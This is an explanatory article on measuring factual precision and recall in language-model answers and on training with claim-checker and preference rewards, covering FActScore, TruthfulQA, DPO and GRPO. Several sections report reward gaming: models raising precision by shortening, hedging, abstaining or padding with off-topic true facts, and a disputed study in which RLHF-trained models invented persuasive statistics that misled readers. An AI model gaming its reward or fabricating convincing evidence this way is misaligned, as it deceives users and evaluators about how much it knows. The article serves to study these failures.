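# Factual precision and informativeness when language models are rewarded for correct claims

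## Claims, precision and recall, and the two kinds of feedback

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually mix true statements with false ones, called hallucinations, in their longer answers. Since 2023, developers have tried to reduce hallucinations by training models with automatic fact-checkers. A checker splits an answer into individual statements, looks for evidence on each, and returns the fraction that the evidence supports. Training then makes answers with a high fraction of supported statements more likely.

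The weakness of this scheme is that a model can raise the fraction of correct claims by saying less, as well as by making fewer mistakes. Most chatbots are also trained on human preferences, which tend to favor full and confident answers. We therefore have to measure how much correct content disappears along with the errors, which requires a few definitions.

### One answer, nine claims

A claim is a single factual statement taken from an answer so that it can be checked on its own. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which made the fraction of supported claims a standard score, calls it an atomic fact. Its opening example is a short biography of the actress Bridget Moynahan written by a language model. *Factuality* (O'Connor, 2025), a set of lecture slides, reprints the nine claims extracted from that biography.

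| Claim | Evidence | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| She is American | Born in Binghamton, New York | Yes |
| She is an actress | Film and television roles since 1999 | Yes |
| She is a model | Magazine covers in the 1990s | Yes |
| She is a producer | Known for acting and modelling | No |
| Known for *Grey's Anatomy* | No such role among her credits | No |
| Known for *I, Robot* | Played Susan Calvin in the 2004 film | Yes |
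| Known for *Blue Bloods* | Played Erin Reagan from 2010 to 2024 | Yes |
| Studied acting | Took acting classes | Yes |
| Studied at the American Academy of Dramatic Arts | No sign of it in accounts of her training | No |

Let S be the number of supported claims and T the total number of claims. With S = 6 and T = 9, the factual precision is P = S/T = 6/9, or 66.7%, the figure Min and colleagues print beside the answer. The remaining third is the answer's hallucination rate. Its detail level is S, or six supported claims. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes detail level from length, because invented claims also make an answer longer.

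Splitting an answer into claims makes it possible to measure how much of it is correct. A second biography in the same example wrongly describes Moynahan as a filmmaker who co-created a soap opera with her husband, and it scores 10%. A pass-or-fail grade would give both biographies zero. Grading by the sentence is also too coarse, because ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 claims on average in 2023, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

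A claim is "supported" if the available evidence backs it, which is a weaker standard than truth. Min and colleagues used English Wikipedia as their evidence. When they searched the whole web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about little-known people, they found support for three, including the title of a memoir. Later checkers search the web from the start, but Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that a true claim still gets the same label as a false one when the search finds nothing useful.

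Some labels also depend on the checker's judgment. Moynahan co-produced a short film released in 2023, so a lenient checker with up-to-date evidence might accept "producer". Because the answer has only nine claims, changing that one label would raise precision by eleven points, to 7/9, or 78%. Annotators for FActScore had the same disagreement about the actor Chadwick Boseman, who had produced one music video.

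Those annotators could also label a claim "irrelevant". Of the eight claims in one sentence about Ylona Garcia's television work, four were supported, two were unsupported, and two were irrelevant because they stated only that a programme she had supposedly appeared in was a TV show. Irrelevant claims stayed in T, so the sentence scored 4/8. VeriScore, the automatic checker that both Chen and colleagues and Amatya and colleagues use, has no such label and counts any supported claim, whether or not it is on topic.

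### Recall and the missing list

Precision is the fraction of an answer's claims that are correct, and recall is the fraction of the claims it should make that it does make. *LongRecall* (2025) formally defines recall as the number of facts in a reference set F that the answer covers, divided by the size of F.

The division is simple, but someone has to supply F. Min and colleagues give an example of a high-precision biography of Mary I of England that omits how she got back into the line of succession and became queen. A reader who knows the history would notice the gap, but a program can detect it only if it has a list that includes that fact, and a request for "a bio" does not come with one. *Beyond Precision* (2026) makes this point about open-ended prompts in general, and therefore draws its reference facts from outside sources and weights them by importance.

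Even with a list of reference facts, matching the answer's claims to it is awkward. One claim may cover a reference fact, or several may cover it only together, so in principle every subset of the answer's claims is a candidate match. Nine claims have 512 subsets, and fifty have about a quadrillion.

Many evaluations use a shortcut. They pick a number K of expected facts, treat S/K as recall, and combine it with precision in a score called F1@K. *VeriFact* (2025) objects that a fixed K doesn't account for the question. Chen and colleagues add that S/K can exceed 1 unless it is capped, and they report S instead. That seems more honest, although S alone doesn't show whether thirty correct claims are plenty or only half of what the question called for.

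In a few narrow settings, the full list does exist. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) uses motor-race data, where the record of the race determines every fact that an answer could correctly state. Free-form race summaries by the model DeepSeek-V3.2 reached a recall of 0.42 at a precision of 0.49, so they were wordy, often unsupported and still incomplete. On a related task, explaining events in the race, the researchers told five models to state every fact that the data could support. Mean recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and only two of the five models improved.

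### Where the reward comes from

This kind of training needs a reward, a numerical score for how good an answer is. A factual reward comes from a claim checker, in which one language model extracts the claims, a search tool fetches passages, and a language model checks whether the passages support each claim. The reward is P or some other formula in S and T, so it does not depend on whether the person who asked would find the answer useful.

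A preference reward starts from people's choices. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. The Bradley-Terry statistical model links these picks to hidden scores r₁ and r₂ by setting the probability that a rater picks answer 1 to e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂). Equal scores give answer 1 a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives it 73%, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Developers then fit a neural network, the reward model, so that its scores reproduce the recorded picks as well as possible. No step requires anyone to look anything up, so a rater who does not know where Moynahan studied may well prefer the answer that names an academy.

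Human raters are slow and expensive, so a language model often takes their place. This judge model is given two answers and picks one as better. Researchers use judges to supply rewards and to measure results, usually as a win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks a model's answer over that of a fixed comparison model. The comparison model is often the same model before training. In that case, a win rate of 50% means that training made the answers neither better nor worse according to this judge.

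### From a score to changed behaviour

For any prompt, a model assigns each possible answer y a probability p(y), and training shifts those probabilities towards answers with a high reward. The shift can be very large, so training usually includes a KL (Kullback-Leibler) penalty to limit it. The penalty is β times the average of log(p(y)/p₀(y)) over the trained model's own answers, where β is a constant and p₀ is the model before training. Training maximises the average reward minus this penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and without the penalty the model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

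They also show that, in the ideal outcome, the new probability of an answer is proportional to p₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β). If the reward is plain precision, the Moynahan biography scores 0.67 and a one-line reply that she is an actress scores 1.00. With β = 0.1, the odds of the one-liner against the biography grow by a factor of about 28. With β = 1, they grow by a factor of 1.4, so a stronger penalty reduces the shift towards the short answer but doesn't reverse it.

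Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method for which Rafailov and colleagues' paper is known, does without a separate reward model. Its data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, a better one b and a worse one w, and training minimises

−log σ( β log[p(b)/p₀(b)] − β log[p(w)/p₀(w)] ),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each step raises the probability of b and lowers that of w, and the steps are larger for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. The starting model p₀ sits inside the formula, which is how, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the KL constraint comes built in. The pairs need not come from people. A claim checker can score ten sampled answers and label a high-precision one as better than a low-precision one, and the factual reward enters the training that way. DPO in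 this form is offline training: developers collect and score all the answers beforehand, and as the model changes, those answers resemble its current output less and less.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics, is an online method. The current model writes several answers to one prompt, a reward function scores them, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Suppose the reward is precision and four biographies have 6 of 9, 1 of 1, 10 of 20 and 10 of 12 claims supported. Their rewards are 0.67, 1.00, 0.50 and 0.83, with an average of 0.75, so their advantages are −0.08, +0.25, −0.25 and +0.08. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, and the update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely. The single-claim biography gets the strongest push up, and the one with 10 of 20 claims supported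 gets the strongest push down, although it contains ten times as many supported claims. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard version, which also divides by the group's standard deviation, a step Chen and colleagues leave out. GRPO limits how far any token's probability can move in one update and puts the KL penalty directly into the loss. The updated model then writes a new group of answers.

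### Raising precision without knowing more

Chen and colleagues point out that an answer with one correct fact and an answer with fifty correct facts both have a precision of 100% if neither contains errors, but the single fact is far easier to produce. A model rewarded for precision can raise it in at least four ways without new knowledge.

A model can raise its precision by shortening its answer. Cutting the Moynahan biography to its first three claims raises precision from 67% to 100% but lowers the detail level from six to three. Dropping any claim that is less likely to be right than the answer's average claim raises expected precision, and long answers tend to have more of these claims. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) finds that precision falls as answers get longer, mainly because the model keeps writing after it has used up the facts it knows.

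The model can hedge, or state a claim with less commitment, for example by writing that Moynahan "may have" studied at the academy. Some checkers might mark such a weak statement correct, and others might not count it as a claim at all. A "may" that reflects real uncertainty is useful to the reader, but if the score rises with every "may", it rises just as much when the uncertainty is fake.

A model can abstain from a whole question or a single detail. FActScore averages only over the prompts that a model responds to, so a refused question is not counted. In 2023, ChatGPT's precision was 80% for the most famous people and 16% for the most obscure, so refusing only the obscure names would have raised its average considerably. Min and colleagues anticipated this and recommended reporting the abstention rate and the number of claims alongside the score.

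A model can also raise precision by adding filler claims, which are supported but do not address the question. Adding nine true statements about the television industry to the Moynahan biography brings S to 15 and T to 18, which raises precision to 83%. In an early experiment by Chen and colleagues, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney, said almost nothing else about him, and then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. Shortening and abstaining lower the detail level, but filler raises it, so filler can be detected only by checking the answer against the question. Chen and colleagues observe that a model that recited the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question would score very well on both precision and detail.

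## Truth, informativeness and what raters prefer, 2021 to 2025

In *TruthfulQA*, published two years before FActScore, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) graded each answer separately for truth and informativeness. They wrote 817 short questions that some people would get wrong because of a common misconception, in 38 categories including health, law and superstition. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

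### Two grades for short answers

Lin and colleagues define a truthful answer as one that asserts nothing false. Refusals, expressions of uncertainty and true but irrelevant remarks all qualify, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful. They therefore also grade informativeness, meaning how far an answer reduces the uncertainty the question raised. They loosely compare the two grades to precision and recall, but recall counts only correct facts, whereas a false answer can score highly for informativeness. For example, the false reply that watermelon seeds are poisonous if swallowed scores 0.7 out of 1.

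The three researchers did the grading themselves, without knowing which model had written each answer. They chose from a fixed list of labels, each with a score between 0 and 1, and counted 0.5 or more as a pass. The answer "I have no comment" scores 1.0 for truth and 0.1 for informativeness on the mirror question, but 1.0 for both on the question of who won the 2032 presidential election, because no better answer was possible.

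Hedging a plain statement with "I'm not sure, but I think" also lowers its informativeness score from 1.0 to 0.7. The hedge lowers the truth score of a true statement from 1.0 to 0.8 and raises that of a false one from 0.0 to 0.2. If p is the chance that a statement is right, hedging raises the expected truth score when 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) is greater than p, that is, when p is below 0.5. This seems a sensible incentive, because it favours hedging only on statements that are more likely wrong than right. However, the percentages below are based on the pass mark, and hedging never moves a plain statement across it.

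| Who answered | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), default prompt | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-3, "helpful" prompt | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| GPT-3, blog-post prompt | 35.7% | 86.9% | 24.0% |
| UnifiedQA (60 million parameters) | 58.0% | 49.2% | 8.0% |
| One human with internet access | 94% | 93% | 87% |

The "helpful" prompt told GPT-3 to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. Truthful answers rose by 37.7 percentage points, but answers that were both truthful and informative rose by only 3.2. The other 34.5 points came from answers that were true but gave the reader little or no information. The prompt still helped, because informative but false answers fell from 79% to 42%, and some of those concerned matters such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack.

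The default prompt looks somewhat worse in the table than it should. Lin and colleagues selected 437 of the questions by testing candidates on GPT-3 with that prompt and dropping those it consistently got right. On the 380 questions they did not filter this way, the average truth score was still only 0.28 with the default prompt, compared with 0.60 with the helpful one.

The smallest UnifiedQA model, a question-answering system with about one three-thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, tied the best GPT-3 result for truthfulness, but only 8% of its answers were also informative. The smallest GPT-3 model was truthful on 37.0% of questions and informative on 72.7%. Scaling GPT-3 up to 175 billion parameters made its answers more informative but less truthful.

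### Separate rewards for relevance, facts and completeness

*TruthfulQA* only tested models, but *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) trained one on a similar division of qualities. The model, T5-large, was given relevant passages and answered ambiguous factual questions in a short paragraph. Annotators marked the parts of each answer that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and the facts that the passages contradicted or did not support. They also noted missing information.

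Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each type of annotation. The relevance model scores each sub-sentence, roughly the text between two commas, as +1 or −1. The factuality model does the same for each sentence, and the completeness model gives one score to the whole answer. The standard weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness, and training maximised the weighted total minus a KL penalty.

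These rewards add up over the answer, so an extra correct sentence earns more reward for factuality. Under plain precision, it would not raise the score of an answer that was already fully correct. Suppose the model copies a correct but off-topic sentence from a passage, and the sentence has two sub-sentences. Leaving completeness aside, it gains 0.5 for factuality and loses 2 × 0.3 for relevance, a net loss of 0.1. If the relevance weight is 0.2 instead, the same sentence brings a net gain of 0.1, so the model is rewarded for copying it.

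The trained models' behavior largely matched this arithmetic. When Wu and colleagues lowered the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2, answers became 46% longer. The share of sentences that the factuality model passed rose from 76% to 86%, and the average completeness score rose from −0.23 to 0.24. The share of sub-sentences passed as relevant fell from 64% to 43%. Longer answers were more accurate here, whereas a model writing from memory usually becomes less accurate as its answers get longer. T5 was given the passages and could lengthen an answer by copying from them.

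They also removed each reward in turn. Without the relevance reward, answers were 76% longer than with all three, and only a quarter of their sub-sentences were judged relevant. Factuality also fell, from 83% to 77%, so copying helped only up to a point. Without the factuality reward, the model gave short, direct answers that ignored the passages, and only 64% of sentences were judged factual. Without the completeness reward, answers were concise and mostly factual but left out relevant information.

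These percentages come from the same reward models used in training, which agreed with annotators on only 70% of relevance labels and 78% of factuality labels. But annotators who checked 200 test questions confirmed that training with all three rewards at the standard weights reduced factual errors.

Wu and colleagues also trained a model on an ordinary preference reward, based on the same annotators' choices between whole answers. This model also made fewer factual errors than the starting model, though it produced more irrelevant and repetitive text. The share of sentences passed rose from 75% to 78%, compared with 82% for the three separate rewards. Preference training can therefore improve accuracy, but raters often have much less information, guidance and time than these annotators, who had the source passages, were told to base their choices on every error they could find, and spent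 about six minutes on each question.

### Errors that raters miss

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied crowdworkers' judgments of news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers. One group checked 900 texts for ten kinds of error, and a separate group rated the texts' overall quality from 1 to 5. The study then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors and misstatements of the user's request lowered it much less.

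The difference is probably due to effort, since a refusal is obvious but workers have to look up facts to find an error. Agreement among the workers was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, where 1 is perfect agreement.

In a further experiment, the models received a hidden instruction to sound either cautious and unsure or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, again marked errors, and the three researchers carefully checked a subset of the answers. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

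| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found about twice as many faulty answers among the authoritative ones as among the cautious ones (24.6% against 12.5%), whereas the crowdworkers found fewer than a third as many. Hosking and colleagues observe that the cautious answers tended to be shorter and so contained fewer statements that could be wrong. Precision rewards saying less for the same reason. The researchers checked about 300 answers across five kinds of instruction, so each of their percentages rests on about 60 answers or fewer, and the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is only a few answers. The gap between the 2.2% of authoritative answers that the crowdworkers marked as faulty and the researchers' 24.6% is too wide to be explained by the small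 sample.

Answers that sounded more assertive also got higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. This could mean that confidence impresses raters, or that better answers sound more confident. The experiment with hidden instructions somewhat supports the first explanation, because the same models got their worst ratings when told to sound unsure. But that instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, which would have lowered ratings by itself.

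In the same ratings, crowdworkers preferred longer answers until the text began to repeat itself. Hosking and colleagues did not vary length while keeping content fixed, so the longer answers may simply have been more useful. The researchers connect the pattern to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that a speaker should give as much information as the occasion requires and no more.

In a 2023 study by Kabir and colleagues, people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human-written ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attribute this preference to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style. The study is weaker evidence for a length bias than it may seem, because people still preferred the human answers in most comparisons.

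### The cost of a "maybe"

Hosking and colleagues changed the tone of whole answers, while *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested single phrases such as "I'm certain it's" and "maybe it's". The study showed 25 Americans questions about obscure capital cities with only the opening words of an AI system's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time when the opening was either confident or plain, such as "The answer is", and looked it up about 90% of the time when the opening was hedged. People therefore trust a model that leaves out a warranted "maybe" almost as much as one that says it is certain.

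Readers can use hedges well when the hedges reliably indicate which answers are wrong. In one experiment, participants played 50 rounds in which they gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and got nothing for looking it up. When every confident answer was right and every hedged answer wrong, they made the best choice 97% of the time. In another version, five of the first 20 answers were confident but wrong. Participants made the best choice in 76% of those early rounds and only 86% of the later ones, even though the phrasing was fully reliable again by then. When the five misleading answers were instead correct but hedged, the rate recovered to 98%.

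Raters still penalise hedges. Zhou and colleagues searched for hedges and expressions of certainty in four public collections of preference data, which developers had used to train an open reward model. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the answers raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected answers, at 2.95% against 2.72%, so raters do not seem to like emphatic certainty either. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones.

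These differences are small, and the hedged answers may well have been worse. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine chatbots to express their confidence on multiple-choice questions, 53% of the confident answers were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. A rater who knew the subject would often have had good reason to reject the hedged answer. The preference data do not control for this, because nobody matched the answers for correctness.

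The reward model trained on those data penalised hedging much more strongly than the human raters did. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capitals, with only an opening phrase as each reply. Plain phrases scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged replies means that a rater would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time, a far stronger preference than any in the human choices. Bare opening phrases are unusual input for a reward model, so the size of the gap may be partly an artefact. Even so, training on this reward would discourage hedging, and the chatbots that Zhou and colleagues compared are consistent with this. The GPT-3 and Llama 2 base models hedged more often than they expressed certainty, and the versions trained on human preferences did the opposite.

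### Wrong answers that persuade

If raters miss confident errors, training on their choices could teach a model to make errors that are harder to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on a preference reward. The researchers gave a model a long passage and a question with two possible answers, and it had to choose one and write an argument for it. They trained it with a reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. Then 35 hired readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage.

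Wen and colleagues found that readers approved of the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often after training, but the answers were barely more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, readers accepted 46.7% of the answers before training and 70.2% afterwards. With a reward model fitted to judgments of this task, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. In a programming version, where ten students had ten minutes to test each program, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

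The model already invented evidence before training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, it invented convincing statistics and quotations. A claim checker would count these as extra unsupported claims, which would lower precision, but hurried readers took them as reasons to believe the answer.

These numbers are in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one experiment and found no support for the original claim. In the version on the blog of ICLR, the machine-learning conference that had published the original paper, they concede that their evidence is partial but consider the bugs serious enough to threaten the conclusions. The effect remains plausible,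 but for now the findings of Hosking and colleagues and of Zhou and colleagues are more reliable, because their studies of how people judge answers did not depend on a training run.

### A judge model and two Qwens

In one comparison by Chen and colleagues, the judge model, GPT-4o, also tended to prefer answers that contained more errors. They compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, with its non-reasoning counterpart, Qwen 2.5 32B. Each cell with two numbers gives Qwen 2.5 first and QwQ second.

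| Benchmark | Precision (%) | Supported claims per answer | QwQ's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 73.6 → 56.7 | 33.8 → 42.8 | 69.4% |
| FAVA | 57.8 → 44.3 | 25.2 → 34.0 | 65.5% |
| AlpacaFact | 65.7 → 53.1 | 27.4 → 36.3 | 71.1% |
| Biography | 26.5 → 15.5 | 10.1 → 10.7 | 51.2% |
| Factory-Hard | 22.6 → 13.9 | 8.9 → 8.8 | 75.7% |
| FactBench-Hard | 62.2 → 46.1 | 26.1 → 31.5 | 75.4% |
| Average | 51.4 → 38.3 | 21.9 → 27.3 | 68.0% |

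On average, QwQ's answers had five more supported claims than Qwen 2.5's and a precision 13 points lower, and the judge preferred them 68% of the time. QwQ's win rate was highest on Factory-Hard, where it gave no more supported claims than Qwen 2.5, so extra correct detail does not explain very well why the judge preferred less precise answers. Chen and colleagues made the same comparison between DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and its non-reasoning model V3. The judge preferred R1 55% of the time, although R1 had lower precision (44.7% against 55.0%) and fewer supported claims (27.0 against 30.7).

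The judge may have been responding to the amount of apparent detail, true or false. Dividing supported claims by precision suggests that QwQ's answers on Factory-Hard contained about 63 claims, against 39 for Qwen 2.5. This is a rough estimate, because the published precision is an average over answers. But the models also differ in their training, and probably in how they organise an answer and how closely they follow the question. GPT-4o compared whole answers on how well they followed the user's instruction, and Chen and colleagues had no human raters to check its choices. The comparison does show that a large loss of precision need not lower a judge's rating of a model, which matters to anyone who trains a model against such ratings.

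### When more detail is the better answer

A preference for detail is often reasonable. A biography of Mary I that omits how she became queen is worse for the omission, however precise it is. Wu and colleagues used ambiguous questions, so a good answer had to explain each question's possible meanings. They found that ChatGPT's answers were mostly concise and factual but lacked the background needed to clear up the ambiguity. Raters who mark such answers down are noticing a real fault, and the crowdworkers who gave refusals low ratings were right that the refusals had not helped them.

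Whether the preference is reasonable depends on whether the added detail is true and relevant, and a rater can judge relevance much more easily than truth. Most people would sensibly choose the Bridget Moynahan biography, with six supported claims out of nine, over the single correct statement that she is an actress. If a model replaced three of the six supported claims with equally plausible inventions, precision would drop from 67% to 33% and the detail level would fall from six to three. But the biography would be just as long and sound just as confident, so a rater who looked nothing up would have no reason to rate it lower.

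## The fraction of supported claims as a score, and why saying less raises it (2023)

A claim checker looks up every claim, so it would catch the three invented ones that such a rater misses. But FActScore also gives the bare statement that Moynahan is an actress a higher score than the full biography, because of how it averages claims.

### From a biography to a percentage

Min and colleagues define a model's FActScore as the average factual precision of its answers, counting only the prompts it responds to. Each answer has equal weight, so a biography with two claims counts as much as one with sixty.

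The software that Min (2023) released with the paper first splits an answer into sentences. It sends each sentence to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, with eight worked examples and a request to break the sentence into independent facts. For each resulting claim, the program picks five passages from the person's article in an April 2023 copy of Wikipedia. It then gives a language model the passages and the claim, followed by the words "True or False?". In a stricter version, a second program hides each word of the claim in turn and estimates how predictable it is from the passages, and the claim counts as supported only if it passes both tests.

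The program leaves out refusals and any answer from which it extracts no claims. Its general-purpose refusal detector is off by default and detects only answers that begin with "I'm sorry" or contain "provide more".

FActScore checks claims only against the person's own article, so it counts some true claims as errors. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues give the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that correctly names the director of the film *The Devil's Advocate*. Flaherty's article does not mention the director, so FActScore marks the claim as unsupported. But the restriction also makes it harder to pad an answer with facts about other subjects than it is with a checker that searches the whole web.

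### Human labels and the scores of 2023

To test the score, Min and colleagues asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people, chosen to cover different nationalities and levels of fame. Annotators corrected InstructGPT's list of claims, splitting 18% of them and merging 34%. Freelance fact-checkers then labelled each claim, for about $4 per biography. Two people labelled a tenth of the data and agreed on 96% of claims for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI, which combines a language model with a search engine.

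| System | Prompts answered | Claims per answer | FActScore | Score if a refusal counts as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 26.3 | 42.5% | 42.3% |
| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 34.7 | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| PerplexityAI | 90.7% | 40.8 | 71.5% | 64.9% |

ChatGPT leads InstructGPT by 15.8 points when refusals are excluded and by 7.7 points when they count as zero. A score of zero is arguably too harsh, since a refusal contains no false claims.

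The automatic version came within two points of the human score for every system, but only with the best variant for each. The variant that was off by 0.4 points for ChatGPT was 9.9 points too low for PerplexityAI. An accurate average can also hide many wrong labels, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out. When Zhao and colleagues had people label 786 claims from biographies, FActScore's labels matched the majority's on only 70% of them. Their own checker, which searches Google for any claim that Wikipedia does not support, matched on 89%. The annotators could use the whole internet, so much of FActScore's shortfall comes from its narrow evidence. These errors matter more in training than in ranking models, because a reward depends on the labels in a single answer.

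Min and colleagues also ran the automatic version on biographies of 500 other people. The table shows scores for six of the twelve models they tested, using the checker based on ChatGPT. The last column is the product of the two before it and is only a rough estimate.

| Model | Prompts answered | Claims per answer | FActScore | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.2% | 60.8 | 73.1% | about 44 |
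| ChatGPT | 84.2% | 37.0 | 71.6% | about 26 |
| Alpaca 65B | 100.0% | 17.1 | 55.6% | about 10 |
| Vicuna 13B | 76.6% | 50.9 | 46.6% | about 24 |
| Alpaca 7B | 100.0% | 17.4 | 39.7% | about 7 |
| Vicuna 7B | 91.0% | 45.6 | 38.9% | about 18 |

GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored almost the same, although GPT-4's biographies contained far more correct claims. Alpaca 65B scored nine points higher than Vicuna 13B, even though it made fewer than half as many correct claims per answer. Nobody had trained these models to raise their FActScore, so the differences in length came from their ordinary training.

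### Ten claims and the surest one

Suppose a model could state ten claims about a person, and their chances of being right are 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The expected number of correct claims is the sum of the chances, and the expected precision is their average. The table shows how both change when the model states only the claims most likely to be right.

| Claims stated | Expected correct | Expected wrong | Expected precision |
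|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.980 |
| 3 | 2.83 | 0.17 | 0.943 |
| 5 | 4.48 | 0.52 | 0.896 |
| 8 | 6.28 | 1.72 | 0.785 |
| 10 | 6.78 | 3.22 | 0.678 |

Precision is highest when the model states a single claim, and this holds for any list of chances. Let an answer have n claims whose chances average m, and add a claim with chance q. The new expected precision is

(nm + q)/(n + 1) = m + (q − m)/(n + 1).

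The second term is negative whenever q is less than m, so adding a claim that is less certain than the current average always lowers expected precision. Because an average can't exceed the largest number in it, no answer has higher expected precision than one containing only the surest claim, and an answer can match it only if all its claims are as certain as that one. This holds even if the claims aren't independent, because the expected number of correct claims is still the sum of their probabilities of being correct.

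Dropping the last two claims is worthwhile because it avoids an expected 1.5 errors and loses only 0.5 correct claims. Going from eight claims to one avoids another 1.7 errors but loses 5.3 correct claims, including one that was 95% likely to be right. Precision rises at every step, so it can't be used to decide where to stop cutting.

The same reasoning applies to whole questions. A model gets its highest expected FActScore by answering only the question it is most confident about and refusing the rest.

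The surest claim also need not be the one the user asked for. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) took answers to 6,733 questions and had a language model delete the most important information from each answer. For a question about which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the edited answer no longer mentioned the Apache. For open-ended questions, the edit reduced the average answer from 29 claims to 20, yet FActScore stayed about the same. When the editing model replaced the key information with something false, the score fell by only about 5 to 7%.

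Min's software penalizes short answers, although the paper's definition of the score does not. If an answer has T claims, with T at most 10, the program multiplies its precision by e^(1 − 10/T). The multiplier is 1 for ten claims, 0.37 for five and about 0.0001 for one. With this penalty, stating all ten claims in the example becomes the best choice, with a score of 0.678. Beyond ten claims the multiplier stays at 1 and the score is again precision alone, so a model that can state forty facts about someone still gains nothing by stating more than the ten most likely to be correct.

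The penalty also depends on the number of claims, whether or not they are correct, so adding a false claim raises the score of any answer that has fewer than ten claims and at least one correct one. The Moynahan biography has nine claims, so the penalty lowers its score from 66.7% to 59.7%. Adding a false tenth claim lowers its precision to 60.0% but removes the penalty, so its final score rises to 60.0%. According to Min's documentation, the penalty guards against systems that always write very short answers, and it usually doesn't change the ranking of models. Users can switch it off, and the software also reports the unpenalised score.

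### How quickly reliability falls

The proof assumes that some claims are less certain than others. Its result favors short answers in practice only if a model tends to state its more certain claims first, so that longer answers add less reliable ones. Min and colleagues found that precision was lower in the later parts of biographies from all three commercial systems. They suggested that models begin with well-known details such as nationality and profession, and that early mistakes lead to later ones.

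Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o by changing only the length they asked for. For biographies, precision fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For 140 other subjects, such as viruses and scientific concepts, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

These declines are small. If claims are spread evenly over the text, an average of 94.5% for the first 100 words and 90.5% for all 500 means that the extra 400 words are about 89.5% accurate. The longer biography would then contain nearly five times as many correct claims, with precision only four points lower. GPT-4o's reliability falls much more slowly than in the ten-claim example, where the decline is closer to what one would expect for an obscure person. The 100-word version still scores higher, because adding claims that are less accurate than the existing average lowers the score, however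 small the difference.

Zhao and colleagues then looked for the cause and found little sign that errors lead to more errors. An unsupported claim made the next claim slightly more likely to be unsupported, with a correlation of about 0.1, but had no measurable effect on the claims after that. In another experiment, they put a falsehood into the first sentence of each biography and let GPT-4o continue. Precision in the second sentence was 91.5%, compared with 92.0% after the original opening. Over all the later sentences, precision was marginally higher with the falsehood than without it.

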